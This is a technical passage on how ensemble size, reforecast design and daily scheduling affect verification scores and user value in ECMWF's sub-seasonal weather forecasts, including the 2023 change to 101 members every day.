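The threshold-weighted CRPS, another score for the tail, seems to depend much less on ensemble size than the quantile score does. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold, and the threshold-weighted version gives more weight to some of them, such as those above a damaging temperature. Leutbecher pointed out that each of these Brier scores follows the 1 + 1/M law for a reliable ensemble, so any weighted sum does too. A 50-member ensemble therefore scores only 2% worse than an unlimited one, even if the weights pick out only extreme weather. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, likewise found that going from 58 to 7,424 machine-generated members improved this score by less than about 5%, although the larger ensemble sampled the tail far more finely.

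The two results are compatible. Richardson (2022), in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, explains that the Brier score fixes the event and covers all probability levels, whereas the quantile score fixes the probability level and covers whatever events fall there. Averaging the quantile score over all levels also gives the CRPS. The average penalty is 1/M of the CRPS, but for a normal distribution the penalty is about 0.8/M of the quantile score at the median and 4.2/M at the 98th percentile.

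The quantile score for the 98th percentile does not specifically measure how well extreme weather is forecast. As *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) points out, a high quantile of an ordinary forecast is not an extreme outcome. For example, in a week when the whole ensemble is cold, the 98th percentile may be an average temperature.

For an event with a 2% chance, the sampling error of a 51-member ensemble adds only 0.0004 to an expected Brier score of about 0.02. Forecasting 0% or 4% instead of 2% therefore hardly affects the score, but a forecast of 4% would change the decision of someone who takes precautions at 3%.

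### Who gains from a better tail

The cost-loss model is a simple way to describe such a decision. A user can protect against an event at a cost C, or do nothing and lose a larger amount L if it happens. If the chance of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average. The user should therefore protect whenever

p > C/L

Protecting when the forecast probability of exceeding the damaging threshold is greater than the cost-loss ratio, C/L, is the same as protecting when the forecast quantile at level 1 − C/L exceeds that threshold. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 2% therefore depends on the 98th percentile.

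Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists cost-loss ratios from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. All of these users should act on fairly low probabilities. The Brier skill score, by contrast, equals the average value of the forecasts to users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 90% of its weight falls on ratios above 0.1.

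Suppose a grower is drying fruit outdoors. Covering it for a week costs €2,500, and heavy rain would destroy €100,000 worth of uncovered fruit, so the grower should cover it when the chance of heavy rain exceeds 2.5%. The true chance is 1% in 80% of weeks and 6% in the other 20%, so the average is 2%. Without a forecast, the grower's best choice is never to cover the fruit, which loses €2,000 a week on average.

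With a perfect model, the grower acts whenever more than 2.5% of the members have heavy rain. The binomial formula gives the following results.

| Ensemble size M | Members needed to act | Covers fruit in 1% weeks | Covers fruit in 6% weeks | Average weekly saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 10% | 49% | €220 |
| 51 | 2 | 9% | 82% | €462 |
| 101 | 3 | 8% | 95% | €565 |
| Unlimited | over 2.5% | 0% | 100% | €700 |

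Going from 51 to 101 members raises the saving by 22%, mainly because the grower leaves the fruit uncovered in fewer of the riskier weeks. The average Brier score improves by only about 1%. The 51-member forecasts have a Brier skill score of 0.001, hardly better than climatology, yet they provide two thirds of the possible saving. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5 should never act on this event, so extra members help that user only if they prevent a false alarm.

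Katz and Ehrendorfer (2004), in *Bayesian approach to decision making using ensemble weather forecasts*, criticised cost-loss studies for treating the share of members that forecast an event as its true probability, which ignores sampling error. With 101 members, the grower in the example would save slightly more, about €581, by acting only when at least four members show heavy rain. As with shrinking, the best rule depends on the ensemble size as well as the weather.

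Richardson calculated the value of perfectly reliable ensembles for a range of users and events. For an event that happened half the time, going from 10 to 50 members helped every user, and adding more helped less. For an event that happened 5% of the time, going beyond 50 mainly helped users with low cost-loss ratios. For a 1% event and a group made up mostly of such users, value could keep rising up to several hundred members. In his 2001 paper, Richardson found that going from 50 to 100 members significantly benefited these users when the event was extreme and hard to predict.

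These calculations assume that the model is reliable and that users care only about their average expense. Real forecasts can also be valuable despite low Brier skill. In ECMWF's day-5 forecasts for winter 2001–02, the Brier skill score for more than 20 mm of rain in a day was only 0.06, but users whose cost-loss ratio was near the event's 2% frequency could still have gained about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

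### Doing more with the same members

Forecasters can sometimes estimate a tail more accurately without running more members, for example by fitting a smooth curve to the ensemble and reading the probability from it, so that every member contributes to the estimate. *Estimation of seasonal precipitation tercile-based categorical probabilities from ensembles* (Tippett, Barnston and Robertson, 2006) compared this with counting the members that fall in a category. For a normal distribution, fitting reduced the sampling variance of a tercile probability by about 40%, so 24 members did as well as 40 with counting. For an event with a 10% chance, it reduced the variance by about 66%, equivalent to having nearly three times as many members.

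Those figures apply only if the forecaster already knows the spread. If the forecaster has to estimate it from the same members, the calculated reduction for the 10% event falls to 38%, which is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as many members.

The distribution must also have the assumed shape. When Tippett and colleagues fitted a normal curve to a skewed distribution, it did better than counting members in modest ensembles but worse in larger ones, because adding members does not correct the curve's shape. Suppose weekly rainfall in a dry place follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. A normal curve with the same mean and spread would give a 2% chance to an amount that has a 4.7% chance. Counting has a standard error of about 3.0 percentage points for this event with 51 members and 2.1 with 101, while the fitted curve's estimate would be 2.7 points too low even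 with unlimited members.

A more flexible curve can reduce this error, but a small ensemble may contain too little information to choose one. When Tempest and colleagues fitted a two-peaked curve to 50 members, the curve had the gap between its peaks in the wrong place.

Another method is to pool neighbouring grid points and treat the weather at each as an extra forecast for the place of interest. In the German forecasts, pooling 315 points across a 45 km area reduced the sampling error of average rainfall and humidity as much as tripling the ensemble would have. The gain was far less than 315-fold because neighbouring points often had similar weather. The gain was much smaller for temperature about 5.5 km up, which varied little over such distances. Weekly temperature anomalies usually extend over hundreds of kilometres, so pooling nearby points would add little to forecasts of them.

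Pooling neighbouring grid points can also bias the estimate. The grid point that Craig and colleagues studied lay at the edge of a rainy area, and its neighbours had heavy rain more often, so the pooled estimate converged to the wrong probability for that point.

Sub-seasonal forecasts already use weekly averages to reduce noise, and Craig and colleagues suggest that averaging over larger areas could also help. But a weekly average can be close to normal even if the week includes three days of dangerous heat, so a good forecast of the average may not help someone preparing for those days.

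Forecasters can also define the event more broadly, as ECMWF's cyclone maps do with their 300 km radius. More members then contain the event, which reduces the relative sampling error. This suits an aid agency deciding where to send supplies, but a port manager deciding whether to close the port still needs the probability of damaging winds there, which is smaller.

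## Reforecasts and measuring skill with few members

More than half of ECMWF's sub-seasonal model runs are reforecasts rather than real-time forecasts. ECMWF uses reforecasts to correct for the model's drift and to measure skill. Real-time forecasts alone are a poor measure of skill because ECMWF changes its model too often to collect many from any one version, and even a full year of daily forecasts covers only 52 separate weeks.

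### Counting the runs

ECMWF's model description for the S2S database, an international archive of sub-seasonal forecasts, lists reforecasts for every odd-numbered day of the month except 29 February. The list covers the current model version, in use since 13 May 2026, and the user guide gives the same schedule. Seven months have 16 such dates, four have 15 and February has 14, which makes 186. For each date, ECMWF runs 11 members for each of the past 20 years:

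186 × 20 × 11 = 40,920 reforecast runs a year

365 × 101 = 36,865 real-time runs a year

Both kinds of run last 46 days and use the same 36 km grid, so they should need about the same computing time. Unlike this schedule, ECMWF's product catalogue lists reforecast products only for Monday and Thursday runs. This appears to limit what customers can order, not what ECMWF runs.

The reforecast set has grown about eightfold since early 2015. The last column is calculated from the schedules.

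| Period | Start dates a year | Members | Years covered | Runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 52 | 5 | 20 | 5,200 |
| May 2015 to November 2024 | 104 | 11 | 20 | 22,880 |
| Since November 2024 | 186 | 11 | 20 | 40,920 |

In 2024 ECMWF used the whole increase in reforecast runs to add start dates. On the old twice-weekly schedule, the same number of runs would have allowed almost 20 members per date.

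### From 11 members to 101

A raw score from 11-member reforecasts understates the skill of the 101-member forecast that users receive. The adjusted CRPS corrects for the difference. Suppose the ten perturbed members have an average CRPS of 1.10°C in week 4, and the average distance between two of them is 2.0°C. To estimate the score of 100 members, a forecaster subtracts

(100 − 10)/(2 × 10 × 100) × 2.0 = 0.09°C

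This gives 1.01°C. If climatology scores 1.05°C, the adjustment raises the skill score from −0.05 to 0.04. Without it, a useful system would have looked worse than climatology. Similar adjustments exist for other scores. Vitart and colleagues used a fair Brier score for 11-member forecasts of European weather patterns, and *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score* covers forecasts issued as normal distributions.

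### Testing model changes with a few members

Developers have to compare many versions of a model, and running 50 or 100 members for each is slow. In his 2017 talk, Leutbecher tested whether two or four members would be enough. He compared three configurations of the IFS in forecasts out to 15 days, for temperature outside the tropics and wind inside them. The configurations probably differed in how they represented model uncertainty, which he tested in two of the experiments in his 2019 article.

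With two or four members, the ordinary CRPS gave misleading differences between the configurations, while the fair CRPS gave much the same differences as with 50 members. This is because the two scores weight spread differently. Suppose a change to the model increases the average distance from a member to the observation by 0.03°C and the average distance between members by 0.08°C. The expected CRPS would then change as follows, where a negative value is an improvement.

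| Ensemble size M | Change in ordinary CRPS (°C) | Change in fair CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.000 | −0.010 |
| 50 | −0.009 | −0.010 |

A developer who used two members and the ordinary CRPS would reject a change that improves the operational forecast. Leutbecher concluded that two to four members may be enough for standard tests if the members are exchangeable and the score is fair.

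Ben Bouallégue, Ferro and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles*, compared cutting the number of members with cutting the number of days. They wanted to know how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between members on an 18 km grid and members on a 29 km grid, which each need less computing. Their full experiment used up to 50 fine-grid and 200 coarse-grid members on 92 days in summer 2016. They compared four mixtures with the standard 50 fine-grid members at 15 lead times, which gave 60 differences in temperature scores. They then estimated the same differences with less computing.

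| Test | Cost (share of full experiment) | Correlation with full results | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 members on each grid, 92 days | 2.5% | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 4 members on each grid, 92 days | 5% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Full ensembles, 5 days | 5.4% | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 8 members on each grid, 92 days | 10% | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| Full ensembles, 10 days | 10.8% | 0.93 | 0.76 |

For a similar amount of computing, running a few members every day reproduced the full results better than running full ensembles on a few days. But a fair score removes only the bias of a small ensemble, not its noise. In the full experiment, which covered the first 15 days of the forecast, 85% of the differences were statistically significant. This fell to 83% with eight members on each grid, 78% with four and 57% with two. In week 4, a model change may improve the score only slightly, so noise makes the improvement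 harder to detect.

### When members are not exchangeable

The adjustment uses the average distance between the existing members to predict the effect of adding more. It is inaccurate if the existing members are not typical. At short lead times, for example, the control member lies closer to the other members than they do to each other. The control member is in 10 of the 55 possible pairs in an 11-member ensemble, but only 100 of the 5,050 pairs in a 101-member one. It therefore has too much weight in the reforecasts, which is why Spaeth and Roberts leave it out, as do Roberts and Vitart. By week 3, the difference should be small.

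Paired perturbations can cause a larger error. At the time of Leutbecher's talk, ECMWF created its members in pairs, adding a perturbation to the analysis for one member and subtracting it for the other. For normally distributed perturbations, two such opposites start 1.41 times as far apart, on average, as two independent members. The fair CRPS of a two-member ensemble made of opposites would therefore subtract too much for spread and be about 41% too low at the start of the forecast. In a 50-member ensemble, 25 of the 1,225 pairs are opposites, and the error is under 1%. Leutbecher ran his two-member test with members 1 and 2 and again with members 1 and 3. He concluded that ECMWF's method of creating members did not fully meet the condition for fair scores.

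Ben Bouallégue and colleagues found a related problem when each fine-grid member shared its starting perturbation with a coarse-grid member. Members were exchangeable within each grid, but the matched pairs were too close together, and the adjusted score was clearly biased up to day 6.

Lagged ensembles mix members of different ages, and older members usually have larger errors, so a forecaster cannot treat all members as exchangeable. The method of Ben Bouallégue and colleagues can handle this, because it requires only that members be exchangeable within each group and that any two groups have a consistent average distance between their members. Each start date could count as a group. Vitart and colleagues note that lagged ensembles are also harder to calibrate, because the model's drift depends on lead time.

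Statistical corrections can invalidate the adjustment even when the original members are sound. In *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, Roberts tested a neural network that corrects each member of an ECMWF forecast using information from all the others. He trained it on nine-member reforecasts of weekly temperature to minimise the adjusted CRPS. On other nine-member forecasts, the network seemed to improve the anomalies significantly in weeks 2 to 6. With 100 members, the corrected anomalies appeared to be worse than the uncorrected ones.

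The network had learned to exploit the score by making the spread about 20% larger than the error. With three members in training, the spread reached 2.8 times the error. The corrected members were still exchangeable, but adding a member changed the correction applied to all the others, so results with nine members could not show how 100 would behave. A second network, which corrected each member separately, gave consistent results with nine and 100 members. It mostly removed the model's average bias and did little to correct the anomalies. The 100-member test had only 24 start dates, but Roberts found the same effect in a simple mathematical example.

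### Which climatology to subtract

Forecasters usually calculate anomalies by subtracting the average of all the members over the other years. With 20 years and 11 members, the forecast climatology averages 19 × 11 = 209 runs, while the observed climatology averages only 19 values. If weekly temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 2°C and are nearly unpredictable, the forecast climatology has a sampling error of about 0.14°C and the observed one about 0.46°C. An observed anomaly therefore contains more sampling error than a member's anomaly, so even with a perfect model, the observation is not statistically equivalent to another member.

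Roberts and Leutbecher worked out the consequences in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*. With 20-year climatologies, the error of the ensemble mean is too large by a factor of √(20/19), or about 2.6%, while the spread does not change, so a perfect ensemble seems to have too little spread. If forecasters include the year being forecast in both climatologies, the error is too small and the same ensemble seems to have too much spread. For a 101-member ensemble, either effect is larger than the 1% correction for ensemble size in the spread-error test.

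One solution is to give each member its own climatology. The forecaster subtracts from each member the average of the same-numbered member over the other 19 years. The numbering can be arbitrary because the members are exchangeable. Each forecast climatology then has the same sampling error as the observed one, about 0.46°C. The ensemble-mean anomaly stays the same, but the spread grows by 2.6% and again matches the error.

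Roberts and Leutbecher confirmed this with ECMWF reforecasts for 240 start dates, using nine perturbed members as the forecast and a tenth member as the truth. By-member anomalies gave the correct ratio of spread to error, whereas the usual methods did not. The effect on the CRPS was extremely small with 20 years and under 0.5% with five. Against real weather, by-member anomalies improved the scores for some variables and worsened them for others. An ensemble with too much spread, for example, scores better with the usual method because that method gives a smaller spread. The by-member method is therefore more useful for diagnosing a system than for improving its forecasts.

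It would also be awkward to use in real time, because 101 forecast members cannot be paired one-to-one with 11 reforecast members. Roberts and Leutbecher suggest drawing one reforecast member at random from each past year, but expect this to make the products considerably more complicated to produce.

### More members or more start dates

A centre with a fixed number of reforecast runs has to divide them between members, calendar dates and years. For removing bias, years matter most. In each year, the ensemble mean differs from the observation by an error with variance σ²(1 + 1/M), where σ is the spread of a reliable ensemble. Averaging these differences over L independent years gives an estimate of the model's bias with a typical error of

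σ√((1 + 1/M)/L)

With 11 members and 20 years, the error is 0.23σ. Doubling the number of members barely reduces it, while doubling the number of years reduces it to 0.17σ. The table applies the formula to the designs that ECMWF lists for AI Weather Quest, its competition for machine-learning sub-seasonal forecasts. The errors are for a single calendar date and don't include the modest gain from pooling neighbouring dates.

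| Centre | Members | Years | Calendar dates pooled | Runs in the climatology | Error of bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 11 | 30 | 1 | 330 | 0.19σ |
| Japan | 5 | 30 | 2 | 300 | 0.20σ |
| Korea | 7 | 24 | 2 | 336 | 0.22σ |
| ECMWF | 11 | 20 | 2 | 440 | 0.23σ |
| Canada | 4 | 20 | 2 | 160 | 0.25σ |
| China | 4 | 15 | 2 | 120 | 0.29σ |
| United States | 4 | 12 | 5 | 240 | 0.32σ |

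Japan's design estimates the bias more precisely than ECMWF's with about a third fewer runs. But it goes further back in time, when the climate was cooler and observations were sparser, which makes the starting states less accurate. ECMWF's products pool reforecasts from five dates, which helps define the shape of the model climatology.

ECMWF's *Sub-seasonal range forecasts*, part of the user guide, says that the medium-range ensemble has its own set of reforecasts. Vitart and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the medium-range set was needed only for calibration, and that the best design for calibration is not the best for measuring skill. The sub-seasonal set is also used to measure skill, which makes a larger ensemble more useful there.

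In ECMWF's *Control subseasonal re-forecast experiment (2004-2023, 11 members)*, a typical development experiment, a prototype model starts on the first of each month for 20 years. This makes 240 start dates of 11 members each, or 2,640 runs. The table shows how precisely the same number of runs would measure skill if divided differently between start dates and members. The score is the squared error of the ensemble mean at one place, corrected for ensemble size. The table gives standard errors as a percentage of this score, assuming normal distributions, reliable forecasts and independent start dates.

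| Members | Start dates | Error in a model's average score | Error in the difference between two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,320 | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 660 | 6.9% | 5.9% |
| 11 | 240 | 10.0% | 5.6% |
| 100 | 26 | 28% | 5.5% |

Adding start dates improves an estimate of one model's skill far more than adding members, because each date adds a new observed outcome. When two versions of a model are compared on the same dates, much of the chance variation in the observations cancels out, so the split between dates and members matters little. More dates are still better if a change helps in some weather situations and not in others. If the change's true effect varied by 20 percentage points from date to date, the error in the last column would rise to 6.8% with 100 members but only 5.8% with 11.

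However, start dates are not fully independent. Weekly averages from forecasts started two days apart share five of their seven days, and one El Niño can influence a whole winter, so extra dates within the same 20 years add less information than the table implies. Adding years helps more, as Roberts and Vitart found when an apparent signal-to-noise paradox in 80 start dates disappeared in a record of 3,120. Some questions still require large reforecast ensembles. With only ten members, for example, slope attenuation can hide real differences in reliability.

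For extremes, the best choice depends on whether the aim is to find out what weather is possible or how well the model predicts it. For finding out what is possible, every run is useful because it adds another plausible sequence of weather. *Wave Extremes in the North East Atlantic from Ensemble Forecasts* (2013) used archived real-time forecasts for this purpose because the reforecasts of the time provided only about 1% as many cases, with about 4,700 runs compared with 410,000 in the archive. ECMWF now produces nearly nine times as many reforecast runs every year as that old set contained, but this is still only about a tenth of the number in the archive.

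The number of observed events is the main limit on measuring how well a model predicts extremes. An event with a 2% chance each week should occur about 21 times at one place in 20 years. When the true chance is 2%, no member of an 11-member ensemble predicts the event 80% of the time. If any member does predict it, the forecast probability is at least 9%. The fair Brier score can still estimate the average score of a larger ensemble, but 11-member reforecasts cannot directly test whether events happen 2% or 3% of the time when 101 members give them that chance. More reforecast members would let forecasters issue and test such probabilities for past dates, but getting more observed events would require reforecasts for more years.

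## ECMWF's change from 51 members twice a week to 101 every day

In June 2023 ECMWF began running about seven times as many real-time sub-seasonal members each week. By the 1 + 1/M law, the larger ensemble should improve the average CRPS by about 1%. With daily runs, users no longer have to rely on a forecast that may be three days old. ECMWF introduced both changes on the same day, so separating their effects takes some care.

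### The system before 2023

ECMWF's sub-seasonal forecasts became operational in October 2004. According to Vitart and colleagues, the first version ran every Wednesday and reached 32 days ahead, with a grid spacing of about 110 km and 40 vertical levels. ECMWF ran it separately from its other ensembles until 2008, when it merged the sub-seasonal and medium-range systems. Each sub-seasonal forecast was then a medium-range forecast that continued on a coarser grid, which saved computing because the early part of the run served both purposes. ECMWF began running the forecasts twice a week in 2011 and extended them to 46 days in 2015.

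ECMWF's *Detailed model description* lists the later changes. In March 2016 the grid spacing in the later part of the forecast fell from about 64 km to about 36 km. In November 2016 ECMWF added a finer ocean model with active sea ice, and in May 2021 it raised the number of vertical levels from 91 to 137. The ensemble had 51 members throughout, because each sub-seasonal member continued a medium-range one.

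A new supercomputer in Bologna allowed ECMWF to make a larger change. In a talk on the plans, Vitart (2021) proposed running 100 members every day on the existing 36 km grid. ECMWF first scheduled the upgrade for late 2022 but launched it on 27 June 2023 as Cycle 48r1 of the IFS.

### The two configurations

| | Until June 2023 | Since June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 51 | 101 |
| Start dates | Monday and Thursday | Every day |
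| Real-time runs a week | 102 | 707 |
| Grid spacing, days 0 to 15 | about 18 km | about 36 km |
| Grid spacing, days 15 to 46 | about 36 km | about 36 km |
| Vertical levels | 137 | 137 |
| Forecast length | 46 days | 46 days |
| Relation to the 15-day ensemble | Continuation of it | Separate from day 0 |

Separating the two ensembles made 101 sub-seasonal members computationally feasible. On the same day, ECMWF refined the grid of its 15-day ensemble from 18 km to 9 km. If sub-seasonal forecasts had still been continuations of medium-range ones, ECMWF would have had to run an extra 50 members on the 9 km grid for 15 days before continuing them. Running the sub-seasonal forecasts separately also allowed them to have a different number of members and their own reforecasts. Unlike before the 2008 merger, both ensembles use the same model apart from the atmospheric grid.

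The separation also removed the change of grid on day 15 of the old forecasts. The two grids had different coastlines and terrain heights, according to *Extended-Range Forecast*, a page of ECMWF's former user guide. The temperatures forecast for a town could therefore jump at that point for no meteorological reason. Lang, Schepers and Rodwell (2023) note in *IFS upgrade brings many improvements and unifies medium-range resolutions* that a single grid also makes rainfall totals simpler to calculate.

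The trade-off is that the first 15 days of the sub-seasonal forecast are now coarser than before. ECMWF also produces two ensembles from the same midnight start, one with 51 members on a 9 km grid and the other with 101 members on a 36 km grid. Anyone who wants a continuous forecast from tomorrow to week 6 has to either use the coarser one throughout or join the two.

### What users wanted

Vitart and colleagues write that users supported the new configuration in a 2021 survey, but they don't give the questions or results. This may be the survey that Hewson and Vintzileos (2021) report in *Survey Results*. They ran it partly to prepare for the planned upgrade, and received 120 responses about ECMWF's maps and charts for days 16 to 45.

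ECMWF's *User Voice Corner* (2022) includes some individual comments on the plan. A user from the energy sector, where companies run their own models every day, said daily updates were the most important part and a larger ensemble would be "nice". Another user also wanted daily forecasts but said 100 members is a lot of data and asked ECMWF to group them into a few typical scenarios. These are only a few comments, but they suggest that some users valued frequency more than ensemble size.

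Adding members also could not fix one of users' complaints. In a report on how national weather services use its forecasts, ECMWF (2021) described some dissatisfaction with "weak or incorrect signals" at longer lead times and attributed it to unrealistic expectations. A larger ensemble produces fewer false signals, but it also makes the typical signal on a map look weaker. If 4% of the variance is predictable, going from 51 to 101 members makes the typical ensemble-mean anomaly about 8% smaller, because less of it is noise.

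### The scorecard for 101 members

Vitart and colleagues tested the larger ensemble by running forecasts from 336 past dates, the first of each month from 1989 to 2016. They compared the CRPSS of 51-member and 101-member ensembles for 20 variables in weeks 1 to 4, separately for the Northern Hemisphere and the tropics. The variables included stratospheric winds, rainfall, soil temperature and air temperature two metres above the ground.

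The larger ensemble did better in all 160 comparisons. Every improvement was statistically significant in a test that recalculated the scores from 10,000 random resamples of the forecasts.

A significant improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be very small. The article gives no figures for the individual gains. The only number on the scorecard is 0.01, presumably the difference in CRPSS that a standard-sized symbol represents. Theory predicts gains of about this size or less. The predicted gain is about 0.004 when an unlimited ensemble would have a skill score of 0.60, as it might early in the forecast, and about 0.009 when it would have a score of 0.05, as it might in week 4.

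Such small gains can be statistically significant because the test averages over many forecasts and a large area. Suppose that the 51 members were among the 101, and that the forecasts follow normal distributions. The gain then varies from one forecast to the next by about 11 times its average size. At a single place, the average gain over 336 independent forecasts would be about 1.7 standard errors above zero, below the usual threshold of about 2. If a hemisphere contains 20 areas with unrelated weather, averaging over them raises this to more than 7 standard errors. These figures are calculated, not observed, but they show why a 1% improvement can pass every test on a hemispheric scorecard and still be too small for a forecaster in one city to notice.

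The result was also largely expected, because adding exchangeable members always improves the expected CRPS. The scorecard shows this benefit in practice, including for surface variables in weeks 3 and 4. It compares only two ensemble sizes, so it cannot show how the score converges as the ensemble grows. It also leaves out weeks 5 and 6 and the middle latitudes of the Southern Hemisphere.

Lang and colleagues, citing Vitart and colleagues, describe the effect of the larger ensemble and daily runs as "substantial skill improvements". Whether the gain from the larger ensemble alone is substantial depends on the comparison. It improves the CRPS itself by about 1%, but in a week with very little skill this can increase the advantage over climatology by nearly a third.

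### Cyclone maps from one forecast

Vitart and colleagues also used the forecast of 7 January 2021 to compare the chance that a tropical cyclone would pass within 300 km during week 4, calculated with 51 members and with 101. The two maps of the southern Indian Ocean and western Pacific look much alike, but with 101 members the probabilities were higher in the Mozambique Channel and to the west and northeast of Australia, and lower east of the 180° meridian. Cyclones struck in the first three areas but not in the fourth.

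This is only an illustration, because such differences would appear in any week. If the true chance of a strike is 10% and the smaller ensemble is part of the larger one, chance alone typically makes the two probabilities differ by about three percentage points. The maps change colour at 5%, 7%, 10% and 15%, so a three-point difference is often enough to move a place into another band. The larger ensemble's probabilities will be closer to the model's true probabilities on average, but in any single week the smaller ensemble may look better by chance.

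Vitart and colleagues highlighted four areas on a map that covers about a third of the Southern Hemisphere. Measuring the improvement would require many such maps, each scored over its whole area. The improvement in the Brier score should again be about 1%.

### How much fresher daily forecasts are

Under the old schedule, ECMWF started a new forecast every Monday and Thursday. The latest one was a day old on Tuesday and Friday, two days old on Wednesday and Saturday, and three days old on Sunday. Its average age over the week was 1.3 days, not counting production and delivery time. Daily runs remove this delay. They also make it easier to pool forecasts from successive days into a larger ensemble.

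Vitart and colleagues tested how a forecast's age affects its predictions of the MJO. They compared reforecasts started on 1 November and 1 February in 1989–2016 with others started three days earlier, and scored both against the same observed weather. The newer reforecasts had a significantly higher correlation with the observations. Both sets had five members, so ensemble size cannot explain the difference. But the experiment covers only 56 pairs of reforecasts. The average benefit of the daily schedule must also be smaller than the difference found here, because under the twice-weekly schedule the latest forecast was three days old only on Sundays.

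The 100-member forecasts of Roberts and Vitart allow a rough comparison of the two changes for the NAO. Between days 20 and 30, the correlation between their ensemble mean and a left-out member fell by about 0.011 a day. This rate measures how quickly predictability fades within the model. The table compares this loss with the gain from extra members, calculated for a reliable ensemble with the same amount of signal.

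| Change | Gain in NAO correlation, days 20 to 30 |
|---|---|
| 101 members instead of 51, any day | about 0.01 |
| Daily runs, Monday and Thursday | 0 |
| Daily runs, average over the week | about 0.014 |
| Daily runs, Sunday | about 0.03 |

On average, the extra members and the daily schedule help by similar amounts. Someone who looks at the forecast only on Mondays gains only from the extra members, but someone who must decide on a Sunday gains about three times as much from the daily schedule as from the extra members. The balance will differ for other variables. For example, extra members help more for the far tails of the distribution.

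### The reported rise in North Atlantic Oscillation skill

Vitart and colleagues report a much larger benefit from daily forecasts in another experiment. ECMWF sorts the weather over the Atlantic and Europe into a few recurring patterns called regimes. For one of these, the positive phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation, the fair Brier skill score on day 15 was 0.22 with twice-weekly forecasts and 0.35 with daily forecasts.

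The larger ensemble did not contribute to this rise, because both sets of forecasts had 11 members. The fair score also removes the expected effect of ensemble size.

The rise also probably does not measure the benefit of fresher forecasts. The daily set covered December to February in 20 winters, and the twice-weekly set consisted of the Monday and Thursday forecasts from the same experiment. Because the graph plots skill against lead time, it compares forecasts of the same age. A 15-day forecast that starts on a Tuesday should be as skilful, on average, as one that starts on a Monday.

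The age of the forecasts would matter only if the twice-weekly set reused an old forecast on days without a new one. The forecast counts suggest that it did not. Vitart and colleagues give about 520 forecasts for the twice-weekly set, which matches the number of Mondays and Thursdays in 20 winters, and 1,800 for the daily set, which matches the number of days.

The rise from 0.22 to 0.35 would be surprisingly large even if old forecasts had filled the gaps. A score that fell steadily from a perfect 1 to 0.35 by day 15 would lose about 0.04 a day, so a delay of 1.3 days would account for less than half of the rise. Chance does not easily explain the rest, because choosing two days a week would typically shift the score by about 0.04, according to a rough calculation that treats the forecasts as independent.

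The article does not resolve the question, so the daily schedule may not bring a gain of this size. The MJO experiment is better evidence because it compares newer and older forecasts of the same weather.

### Why ECMWF did not refine the grid

ECMWF could have used the new computing power for a finer grid. Vitart and colleagues based the decision against this on experiments with grid spacings down to 9 km. *Extended-range prediction*, a 2019 ECMWF memorandum, describes these experiments in detail. The finer grids gave the model a more realistic climate and more realistic extremes, but produced no statistically significant change in sub-seasonal skill scores. Using a finer grid for only the first 15 days also had no significant effect on forecasts for weeks 3 and 4, so ECMWF could drop the 18 km stage.

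Evidence from the operational system supported the same conclusion. In a 2014 study, Vitart could not attribute the improvement in ECMWF's sub-seasonal forecasts since 2004, even the improvement in MJO forecasts, to finer atmospheric grids.

A finer grid may still help, even though the experiments found no significant effect. Changing the grid changes every member, so a comparison of two grids contains more random noise than a comparison of 51 members with a set of 101 that includes them. A test that detects a 1% gain from more members could easily miss a 1% gain from a finer grid. The experiments do make a large benefit from a finer grid unlikely, at least for weekly averages over wide areas.

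A finer grid would also have had to bring a large benefit to be worthwhile. Halving the grid spacing makes the atmospheric model require roughly eight times as much computation, because it has four times as many columns of grid boxes and needs about twice as many time steps. The table shows roughly how many members ECMWF could have run every day with the same amount of computation.

| Grid spacing | Members for the same cost | Expected CRPS, compared with an unlimited ensemble on the same grid |
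|---|---|---|
| 36 km | 101 | 1% worse |
| 18 km | about 13 | 8% worse |
| 9 km | 1 or 2 | at least 50% worse |

An 18 km model would have had to improve the CRPS by about 6% just to make up for its smaller ensemble. These figures are approximate, partly because the ocean model keeps the same grid, so the computing time needed rises somewhat less steeply than estimated.

In the medium range, ECMWF instead kept 51 members and refined the grid to 9 km. Lang and colleagues report that Cycle 48r1 improved most medium-range scores for surface weather by 2% to 6% and reduced errors in the central pressure of tropical cyclones by around 20%. Other changes to the model contributed to the surface scores, but the finer grid was the main reason for the better cyclone pressures. A finer grid can represent the steep pressure gradients around a storm, and this helps a few days ahead, when the forecast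 still contains enough information about that storm. By week 4, forecasters are usually trying to predict whether there will be a cyclone in the region at all.

### What the extra runs cost

Vitart and colleagues' 2022 article does not give the computing time or energy that the new configuration needs, but Vitart's talk the year before included a table of the costs of different configurations. Schloer and colleagues report energy use only as a ratio, with a 46-day run of their machine-learning model using about 200 times less energy than a run of the IFS.

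A count of simulated days gives some idea of the increase. One member-day is one member run forward by one day. Before the change, the first 15 days of each forecast came from the medium-range ensemble, which ECMWF was running anyway. The sub-seasonal system therefore added only days 15 to 46:

102 runs × 31 days = 3,162 member-days a week

(The continuation actually started from day 14, according to the former user guide, which would make the total 3,264.) Since June 2023 the system has had to simulate all 46 days itself:

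707 runs × 46 days = 32,522 member-days a week

This is about ten times as many, all on the 36 km grid. The table breaks the increase down into its three parts.

| Step | Member-days a week | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 51 members, twice a week, from day 15 | 3,162 | |
| The same runs, but from day 0 | 4,692 | 1.5 times |
| Every day instead of twice a week | 16,422 | 3.5 times |
| 101 members instead of 51 | 32,522 | 2.0 times |

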